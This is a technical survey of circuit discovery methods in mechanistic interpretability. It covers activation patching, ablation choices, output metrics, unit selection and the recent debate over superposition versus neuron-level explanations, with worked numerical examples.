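# Finding the parts of a neural network used on chosen inputs: methods, tests and limits

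## What it means to explain a model on chosen inputs only

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a network automatically, without recording what any of them is for, so researchers have to work that out from the finished network. One way to make the job manageable is to choose some *target inputs* (a single prompt, a set of examples of one task, or a slice of data such as code in one programming language) and look only for the parts of the network that produce its outputs on those inputs. The parts and connections that a researcher proposes as the source of the network's behaviour on the target inputs form a *circuit*.

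### The transformer as a graph

Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for being the next token. These scores are called *logits*, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps between tokens and logits in the way most circuit research now does. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector starts a running total at the token's position, called the *residual stream*, which each layer adds to in turn. An attention layer consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel, each carrying information from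 one token's position to another's. An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) comes next and processes the total at each position separately. Heads and MLP layers both compute their results from the current total and add them to it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the total into logits.

Because every part only adds to the running total, each earlier contribution remains a separate term in the sum. A head in layer 10 therefore receives the output of a head in layer 2 both directly and through the layers in between. A diagram in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) replaces the single running total with separate arrows, one from each earlier part to each later part that can receive its output. The parts and arrows form a graph without loops, running from the input tokens to the logits.

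An *edge* in this graph is a connection through which one unit's output enters another unit's input. A *unit* is any kind of part that a method may keep or remove: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron inside an MLP layer, a learned feature, a piece of a weight matrix, or an edge itself. The choice of unit greatly changes the size of the problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five language models that each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, but between about 229,000 and 350,000 MLP neurons.

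If G = (N, E) is the whole graph, with nodes N and edges E, a circuit is a smaller graph with some of those nodes and edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses this definition but points out that a task, such as addition, has no formal definition in circuit research. In practice, a task is a dataset of prompts and right answers that researchers take to be representative.

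### Where the idea of a circuit came from

The word "circuit" entered the field through image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that its basic elements are features, meaning directions in a layer's activity that respond to something recognisable, and defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. Their best-known example is a family of neurons that respond to curved lines, each at its own orientation. They traced the incoming weights back to simpler line and curve detectors and found the strong positive weights laid out along the shape of the curve. They then set the weights by hand based on this understanding, and the handmade version behaved much like the trained one. They also found that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such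 as cat faces and the fronts of cars. This obstacle has influenced which units researchers choose ever since.

Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language, in transformers with at most two layers and mostly without MLP layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) extended it to a larger model trained on ordinary text, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Their circuit of 26 heads carries out a procedure that a person could follow. It identifies the names so far, discards the one that has occurred twice, and outputs the one that remains.

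This work changed the meaning of "circuit". Olah and colleagues read the curve circuit off the weights, without first choosing a set of pictures that it had to explain. Wang and colleagues defined a circuit as the subgraph responsible for some behaviour, with whole heads as nodes, and they measured the behaviour on sentences generated from 15 templates. In principle, different sentences may give a different circuit. Most later work has kept this dependence on inputs. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the slowest part of the search, removing connections one by one. For prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where a sensible completion must exceed 17, their algorithm kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

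### Removing parts and measuring the difference

Researchers test whether a part of the network matters by *ablating* it and looking at the output. Ablating a unit means replacing its value with zero, its average over some set of inputs, or its value on a different input. To run a circuit on its own, researchers ablate everything outside it.

One of two common measures of the output is the *logit difference*, which is the model's score, or logit, for the right next token minus its logit for a chosen wrong one. Suppose that after the sentence above "Mary" has a logit of 14.0 and "John" has 10.5, a difference of 3.5. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so "Mary" is e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable as "John". If ablating a head changes the logits to 12.5 and 11.5, the difference drops to 1.0 and the odds to less than 3 to 1, so the head contributed a good deal. For GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues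 measured an average difference of 3.56 over more than 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them.

The same model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, with most of the remainder on words that were neither name. The logit difference leaves out those words. *KL divergence* instead compares the full model's whole distribution with the circuit's. It is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) × ln(P(t)/Q(t)), where P(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t and Q(t) is the probability that the circuit gives it. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

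Suppose the full model puts 60% on "Mary", 20% on "John" and 20% on a single third word, while the circuit puts 30%, 10% and 60% on them. Both make "Mary" three times as likely as "John", so they have the same logit difference, ln 3 or about 1.10, and the circuit is perfect by that measure. The KL divergence is 0.6 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln(1/3), or about 0.33, which reflects the circuit's shift to favouring the third word. That shift may not count as a failure if the question is only how the model chooses between the two names.

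### The whole model or some of its inputs

Researchers in explainable AI, the wider field that includes circuit research, commonly separate local explanations of individual predictions from global explanations of a model's overall behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) lists this among the key distinctions between methods. Explanations in circuit research range from local to global.

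At the global end, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, requiring that a small fraction of the pieces account for the output on any input. At the local end, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explained single completions. For example, a model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and their graph for that prompt shows three main paths, starting from the words that supply the three letters. Tasks, such as picking the right name, and domains lie in between. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, studied a domain by looking for everything that the same four-layer model uses to process CSS, the language that controls the appearance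 of web pages.

The most obvious reason to restrict the inputs is to reduce computation. Conmy and colleagues wrote in 2023 that explaining a language model over its whole training distribution was intractable, and gave this as the reason for the focus on single tasks. Bushnaq and colleagues have since decomposed a whole, though very small, language model, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect the largest models to require several orders of magnitude more scale. Their own CSS decomposition took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and returned 1,638 pieces, compared with 9,972. But restricting the inputs doesn't always save computation. Ameisen and colleagues must train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, with up to 30 million features, before they can explain any prompt, which is worth doing only if they go on to study many prompts.

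Restricting the inputs also gives researchers a question they can finish answering, such as "which heads make the model prefer Mary to John?", whereas "how does this model work?" has no natural stopping point. An answer to the narrower question is enough for many practical purposes. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour might require understanding it only over a narrow range of tasks, while formal verification might require the entire range.

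Other people can also check the answer. With the inputs and the measure fixed, anyone can ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and see whether the measured value stays close to the full model's. A looser account of what the heads seem to be doing would be hard to prove wrong. Wang and colleagues ran several such tests on their own circuit, and it failed the hardest one.

### What stays unexplained

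This approach leaves part of the network unexplained, and that part may still be doing something important. The Mary-and-John circuit contains only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm to the task, but removing all of them together made the model unable to perform it. Wang and colleagues also found heads that normally do not carry the answer to the output but do so when the usual heads are removed. A researcher who judged each part by its effect in the intact model would have missed these heads.

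Some methods collect the unexplained parts of a model in a *catch-all component*, so that the explained and unexplained parts together still reproduce the model. This component records what is missing from the explanation but doesn't explain it. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the catch-all consists of *error nodes*, which represent whatever the learned features fail to reconstruct. In one of their examples, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal had come from.

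A circuit may also fail on inputs that seem similar to those it was found on. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four standard tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one variant still worked on another. The circuits worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced sentences of the Mary-and-John kind one at a time and found that the circuits in GPT-2 depend heavily on the order of the names. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, so the published successes probably make the general problem look easier than it is.

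### Five methods and three demands

There are five main ways to search for the parts that matter on the target inputs:

- *Activation patching* copies an internal value from one run of the model into another, typically between a clean prompt that shows the behaviour and a corrupted near-copy in which the behaviour changes, and measures the effect on the output.
- *Attribution patching* uses gradients, the rates at which the output responds to small internal changes, to estimate what activation patching would show for many units at once.
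- *Learned masks* attach an adjustable switch to each unit, and training then turns off as many switches as it can while holding the output steady.
- *Attribution graphs* follow a single prompt through learned features, with the help of *transcoders*, which are trained substitutes for MLP layers.
- *Targeted parameter decomposition* splits the weight matrices themselves into the pieces that the target inputs use and a catch-all for everything else.

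Users want three things from any of these methods, and the three trade off against one another. The first is *faithfulness*, meaning that the circuit alone should closely reproduce the full model's behaviour on the target inputs. The second is *locality*, meaning that the result should apply only to those inputs, so that its limits are known and an edit based on it doesn't change other behaviour. The third is that the method should take little time and compute.

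Activation patching measures each unit's effect directly, but it needs a separate run of the model for every unit. Gradients take only a few runs to score all the units, but the scores are approximate.

Locality is hard to achieve, even for circuits that clearly matter to their own task. Li and Subramani built circuits from whole heads and MLP layers for six tasks, then compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The gap was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of scoring the units and 5.4 with another. Most of each circuit was also needed for the other tasks.

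Explaining a model only on chosen inputs also takes extra computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried training their decomposition on the target inputs alone, using two short prompts. It reproduced the model's outputs on those prompts, but removing any of the resulting pieces badly disrupted the model on unrelated text. Their method therefore also trains on ordinary text that the user isn't trying to explain, only to keep the pieces from interfering with the model on such text.

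## Choosing the inputs, the quantity to explain and the units

Before running any of these methods, a researcher must choose which inputs to explain, which number computed from the output will measure the behaviour, and what kind of part to keep or remove. All three choices affect which circuit the method finds.

### One prompt, one task or one domain

The narrowest target, a single prompt, avoids averaging over examples that the model may handle differently, but the result may not hold for any other prompt. Narrow inputs can also make separate mechanisms hard to tell apart. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed their four-layer model on just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". They found 77 active pieces of weight matrix, while the full decomposition of the same model by Bushnaq and colleagues had 1,708 pieces active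 on those prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the gap to merging. If two mechanisms always work together in fixed proportion on the target inputs, nothing in the data distinguishes them, and the method can treat them as one.

Most circuit research uses a templated task, a set of hundreds of prompts that share a few sentence patterns but differ in the words that fill them. Templates make it easy to write a right answer, a wrong answer and a matching contrast prompt for every example. The drawback is that templated prompts are unlike most of what people write.

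A domain such as CSS code is closer to ordinary use, but it has no single right answer to score and no obvious near-copy of each input. The researcher can only steer the result by choosing what goes into the data. Vigouroux and Sharkey removed the comments from their CSS files because comments are written in natural language, and the result would then have included the parts of the model that process it.

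### What a contrast prompt selects

Many methods compare a clean prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", with a corrupted one. They count a unit as important if the difference in its value between the two prompts affects the output. The choice of corruption therefore determines much of what the circuit explains.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) corrupts the prompt by putting in three unrelated names: "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". Neither Mary nor John appears and no name occurs twice, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should drop from about 3.5 to near zero. Any part that depends on the names will differ between the two runs, whether it registers which names are present, detects the repetition or copies the answer to the end. A part that only handles grammar, for example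 by registering that "gave a drink to" calls for a person, will have much the same value in both runs. Copying that value from one run to the other changes little, so the part is left out of the circuit.

Another option is to change a single word: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", and the logit difference turns negative. The two prompts are identical up to the second "Mary". Attention in these models carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so every internal value before that word is also identical, and copying one from either prompt to the other has no effect. Units at the first two names therefore score zero, although the model could not answer without them. The test finds only the part of the computation that works out which name occurred twice and uses the result.

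Both questions are reasonable, but a published circuit is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers asked. Haklay and colleagues also studied gender bias, with sentences like "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", where the model may pick the wrong profession for "she". They note that there are several ways to write the contrast prompt and that each would bring out different components. To avoid choosing one, they replaced values with an average over four types of prompt. This is still a contrast, but with a typical prompt from the set.

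Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that for many interesting behaviours, nobody knows enough to write matching pairs. They therefore also scored units against zero, estimating how the output changes as a unit goes from zero to its actual value. This needs only the original prompts. It also credits a unit with everything it contributes, including whatever a well-chosen contrast would have cancelled.

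### What averaging can hide

A typical automatic method scores every edge at every token position on every prompt, then averages the scores over positions and prompts to get one number per edge. Either kind of averaging can hide a mechanism.

Suppose an edge scores +100 at the second "John" and −95 at the last word. Its total is 5, so it ranks below an edge that scores 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere. Summing can also rank an edge too high. An edge that scores 8 at each of 15 positions totals 120 and ranks above one that scores 100 at the single position where it matters.

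Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. To detect cancellation, they ranked the edges by the sum of their signed scores over positions, then by the sum of their absolute scores. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made in the same way from different subsets of the data. To detect the second error, they compared each edge's summed absolute score with its largest value at any position. These lists differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for the control.

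They score each edge separately at each position and include the attention connections between positions. On prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the resulting circuits were about as faithful as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, because a circuit that ignores position must keep an edge at every position if it keeps it at any. But the new circuits are also more informative, because they show where in the sentence each step happens.

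Matching positions across prompts is simple when all the prompts have the same length. In ordinary text, a single word in one prompt, such as "war", may correspond to two words in another, such as "Black Plague". Haklay and colleagues had a language model divide the prompts into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and then pooled the scores within each span. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those found with spans that people had defined. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so sentences with a different structure need a separate analysis.

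Averaging over prompts raises a larger problem, because the model may not use the same mechanism for every prompt in a "task". Rai and colleagues first tested a case where the mechanisms certainly differ. They mixed addition problems with "entity binding" prompts, which list what is in each of several boxes and then ask what one of them contains, and looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the full model's logit difference and 0 is that of a model with every unit ablated.

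| Inputs used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture did well on both tasks because it contained both mechanisms. It shared 28% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and 2% with neither. A researcher who mistook the mixture for a single task would have seen a high score and no sign of the mistake.

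They then looked for the same thing inside single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (three people instead of two), the syntax (passive instead of active) or the subject matter (letters instead of names). For each variant they found a circuit on 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of edges, and tested it on 200 further prompts from that variant and from related ones. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the noise they estimated from resampling. Of the 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither.

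The 7 pairs are the best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. The 86 pairs are ambiguous because one variant's mechanism may include the other's, though some of the gaps in score are large. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for prompts that ask about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. The totals also depend heavily on which variants Rai and colleagues wrote, because 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding. All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred both ways, but only 3 of the 21 pairs for the Mary-and-John task did.

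Data-driven circuit discovery sorts the prompts first and then finds a circuit for each group with any existing method. The version tested groups prompts on which the same edges score highly. This completely separated prompts from different tasks. In the 7 pairs of variants where neither circuit had transferred, it also put most examples of the two variants into different groups. The groups' circuits clearly covered different variants in 4 of those pairs, compared with 2 when the prompts were divided at random. For the other 129 pairs, sorting did not consistently beat random division, so for now it is a way to generate hypotheses about where a task splits, each of which still needs testing.

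### The quantity to explain

The logit difference is useful because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, but it needs one right answer and one wrong one. In the prompt about the war, any later year is a sensible completion, so Haklay and colleagues used the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones.

Probability can also hide large effects, because it changes little near 0 and 1 even when the logit difference changes a lot. If only two names are possible, a logit difference of 3.5 gives the right one a probability of 97.1%, and a difference of 7 gives it 99.9%. A unit responsible for half of the difference of 7 would therefore seem to change the probability by less than three percentage points, and a researcher might well discard it.

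KL divergence covers the whole distribution, but it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a unit pushed the model towards an answer or away from it. It also gives little weight to anything the model rarely does. Suppose the full model gives a probability of 0.1% to the first word of a dangerous reply, and a circuit gives it 0.001% while keeping the other words' probabilities in proportion. The circuit has lost 99% of the behaviour, yet the KL divergence is under 0.004. A researcher interested in rare outputs would do better to measure them directly.

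When there is no obvious wrong answer, researchers can use other measures. To trace how a model finds a state's capital, Arora and colleagues added up the logits of the five likeliest next tokens. This can also mislead, because adding the same amount to every logit raises the sum without changing any probability. Haklay and colleagues also recorded whether the circuit's top token matched the full model's, which they consider closer to actual behaviour than a ratio of scores. This measure doesn't capture confidence, so a circuit that gives "Mary" a probability of 51% counts the same as one that gives it 99%.

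To choose a logit difference, a researcher must already know which behaviour to look for. Vigouroux and Sharkey call this kind of discovery supervised. In their own unsupervised method, the user supplies only inputs. The method keeps the parts of the network needed to reproduce the model's output distribution on those inputs, as measured by KL divergence. The researcher then has to work out from those parts what the model was doing.

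Supervised discovery suits a researcher with a specific hypothesis, but not an auditor who suspects that a model does something odd on certain inputs and can't say what. Unsupervised discovery could help the auditor, but it returns everything that matters on the inputs, interesting or not. When Vigouroux and Sharkey ran their unsupervised method on the numpy and pandas prompts in a 12-layer model, the results included pieces that are active at the start of every line of text. Using the logit difference between "np" and "pd" as a metric would probably have excluded those. Without a metric, only the choice of inputs narrows the question, so details such as comments in CSS files matter a lot.

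### The units

Heads and MLP layers take the least computation to study, because there are few of them and they exist in the model without further training. But a whole MLP layer may do many things on one prompt, so including it in a circuit explains little about any of them. Edges are finer units, because a researcher can keep a head's connection to one later unit and cut its connection to another. There are also far more of them, around a million in Llama-3.1-8B.

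An MLP layer can be divided into neurons. The layer multiplies its input by one matrix to get a list of several thousand numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron. An active neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so removing the neuron has a clear meaning.

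Learned features are directions in a layer's activity that a second network, such as a transcoder, learns. Researchers can also split the weight matrices into pieces. These pieces describe the model's operations, while neurons and features describe the values those operations produce.

### Superposition

Researchers turned to learned features because many neurons appeared to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, Olah and colleagues described a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in activation space and the directions are not all perpendicular.

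One of the toy models that Vigouroux and Sharkey use represents five features with two numbers. Suppose the five feature directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then reading along its own direction gives 1. Reading along the two neighbouring directions gives cos 72°, or 0.31, and along the two far ones cos 144°, or −0.81. If the network sets readings of 0.31 or less to zero, it recovers the feature without error. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, the reading for each is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the network sets to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is not active, gets a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active at the same time. It also makes each of the two numbers hard to interpret, since each changes with several features.

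If real networks work this way, a circuit made of neurons will be hard to interpret, and the features have to be found by another method. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. However, finding these features requires extra training, and they never reproduce the original activity exactly, so part of the model's computation is left in an error term.

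### The return to neurons

Some of the evidence against neurons came from measuring them at the wrong point in the MLP layer. Arora and colleagues observe that earlier comparisons with learned features treated the layer's outputs, after the second matrix, as the neurons. Nothing in the architecture ties a feature to a single output number. In the middle of the layer, the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which gives the individual numbers a special status. On a subject-verb agreement task (choosing "are" after "The parents"), circuits built from these middle numbers were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs. With a better scoring method as well, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly, and circuits of learned features need about the same number of units.

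Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Anthropic researchers had earlier found the same six groups in a different model, using learned features. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

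In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a much more ambitious case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to produce that evidence as a co-author of the 2020 study with the cat-and-car neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the figure depends on the chosen thresholds, including how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

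Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends every token to a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss, a standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. This test is fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and most random passages are obviously unrelated to, for example, a neuron about Colorado. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's stronger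 activations token by token. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the reparable damage from ablating the neuron.

The 92.2% figure is less striking because it covers only the experts that the router chooses. The model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculated that with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. The same post tested 23 models, allowing a 2.9% rise in loss for each. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So there is more to explain in larger models, even though they are relatively sparser.

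*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, supports using neurons as units for a different reason. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. A circuit for a single fact may therefore need many units, each with a small effect that a selection threshold could miss.

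*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. It also reports that neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

None of this shows that language models lack superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If that's right, neurons may be good units for the MLP layers while the values that pass between layers remain mixtures. Other researchers are more sceptical of the whole revision. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more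 than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

The number of neurons needed depends greatly on the other two choices. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 200, even though they counted a neuron again at every token position. They only had to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb, on sentences from a few templates, and they set all the other neurons to their averages. By inneratom-ai's measure, OLMo 7B, a model similar in size to theirs, needs about 105,000 neurons on every token to keep its predictions nearly intact on general text, with all the other neurons set to zero.

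## Removing a component and measuring what changes

Once the inputs, the measure and the units are fixed, a researcher can change one unit's value at a time and see how the output changes. The result depends on the replacement value and on which run it is put into.

### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out a procedure that needs two similar prompts. With the Mary-and-John sentences it goes as follows:

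1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and store its internal values.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, which ends "Mary gave a drink to", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one unit's value with the stored value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Compare the output of this patched run with the other two, then repeat for the next unit.

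If M is the measure of the output, such as the logit difference, the normalised effect of the patch is

effect = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. Patching one head's output at the last word raises it from −3.5 to −0.7. The effect is (−0.7 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 2.8 / 7, or 0.4, so patching this head alone closes 40% of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the effect can also fall outside this range, because a patch may overshoot the clean value or move the difference in the wrong direction.

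Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can appear to restore the right answer when it has only damaged the model. Damage tends to flatten the model's output, so that neither name scores much higher than the other. In the example, this would move the logit difference from −3.5 towards 0, and a patch that reached 0 would score 0.5 without restoring any knowledge of the right answer. They advise also looking at each name's logit separately. Another quick check is to overwrite a unit with its own value, which should change nothing. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that doing this for 320 galaxies reproduced the original predictions exactly.

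### Corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

The procedure above, called *denoising*, puts clean values into a corrupted run. *Noising* puts corrupted values into a clean run, and its normalised effect is (M_clean − M_patched) / (M_clean − M_corrupted). If noising the same head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.1, the effect is 1.4 / 7, or 0.2, half the denoising effect. Noising tests whether the model needs the unit's clean value to keep the behaviour, while denoising tests whether that value is enough to restore it.

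The difference is clearest in a circuit with three units, A, B and C, where C depends on A and B. Suppose A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run, and the researcher changes one at a time.

| How C works | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C drops from 1 to 0, so the test finds both | C stays at 0, so the test misses both |
| C = A OR B | C stays at 1, so the test misses both | C rises from 0 to 1, so the test finds both |

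Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron fires when both words are present there. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head doesn't help while "Peace" is missing, whereas the neuron's clean value already reflects all the earlier steps. Restoring the behaviour is therefore a weak test for late units, since the last step of any circuit will usually pass it.

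OR structures occur when two parts can do the same job. A researcher could find them by removing parts in combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional part. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues instead search for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and compare the results. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do, meaning that the inputs add up.

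The AND, OR and ADDER labels were tested on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small by removing either one or two edges that lead into the same unit. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR edge did little. For ADDER edges, the second removal clearly added to the damage. These results match the labels, but the labels are reliable only if the noising and denoising circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit left out, and comparing the two will wrongly label those edges AND.

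Patching and plain removal can also give different results when no gate is involved. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some cases patching any single unit flips the model's decision, while ablating any single unit doesn't. Suppose a negative total means "John" and two units each contribute −0.5. Setting one to zero leaves −0.5, so the answer is still "John". If that unit contributes +1 on the other prompt, patching in this value gives +0.5 and flips the answer to "Mary". The patch removes the unit's support for "John" and also adds support for "Mary".

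### What to put in place of the removed value

When there is no matching corrupted prompt, researchers have to give the removed unit some other value, and their choice greatly affects how important the unit looks.

Setting a head's output to zero is the simplest way to remove it, but later units may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why zeros gave them noisy results, and they used averages instead. An average removes whatever varies across the inputs and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of inputs matters. A head's average output over normal Mary-and-John sentences would still carry the information that one name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each template to preserve the grammar.

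An average may still be a value that no input produces. If a unit outputs +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest, its average is 0, which it never outputs. Conmy and colleagues cite this kind of argument, from earlier work by Chan and colleagues, as a reason to replace the unit's output with its output on another input. That value is realistic for the unit, but it carries information about the other input. A head that normally passes on "Mary" might now pass on "Susan", and the model may go wrong because it received the wrong name rather than because it lost the right one.

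Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the unit's value with the constant that does the least damage on the target inputs. If M(x) is the full model's output on input x and M_a(x) is its output with the unit fixed at a, this constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(M_a(x), M(x)),

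where L is a measure of the difference, such as KL divergence. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the average. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. Drawing the replacement at random only averages the damage over many constants, each of which is at least as harmful as the best one.

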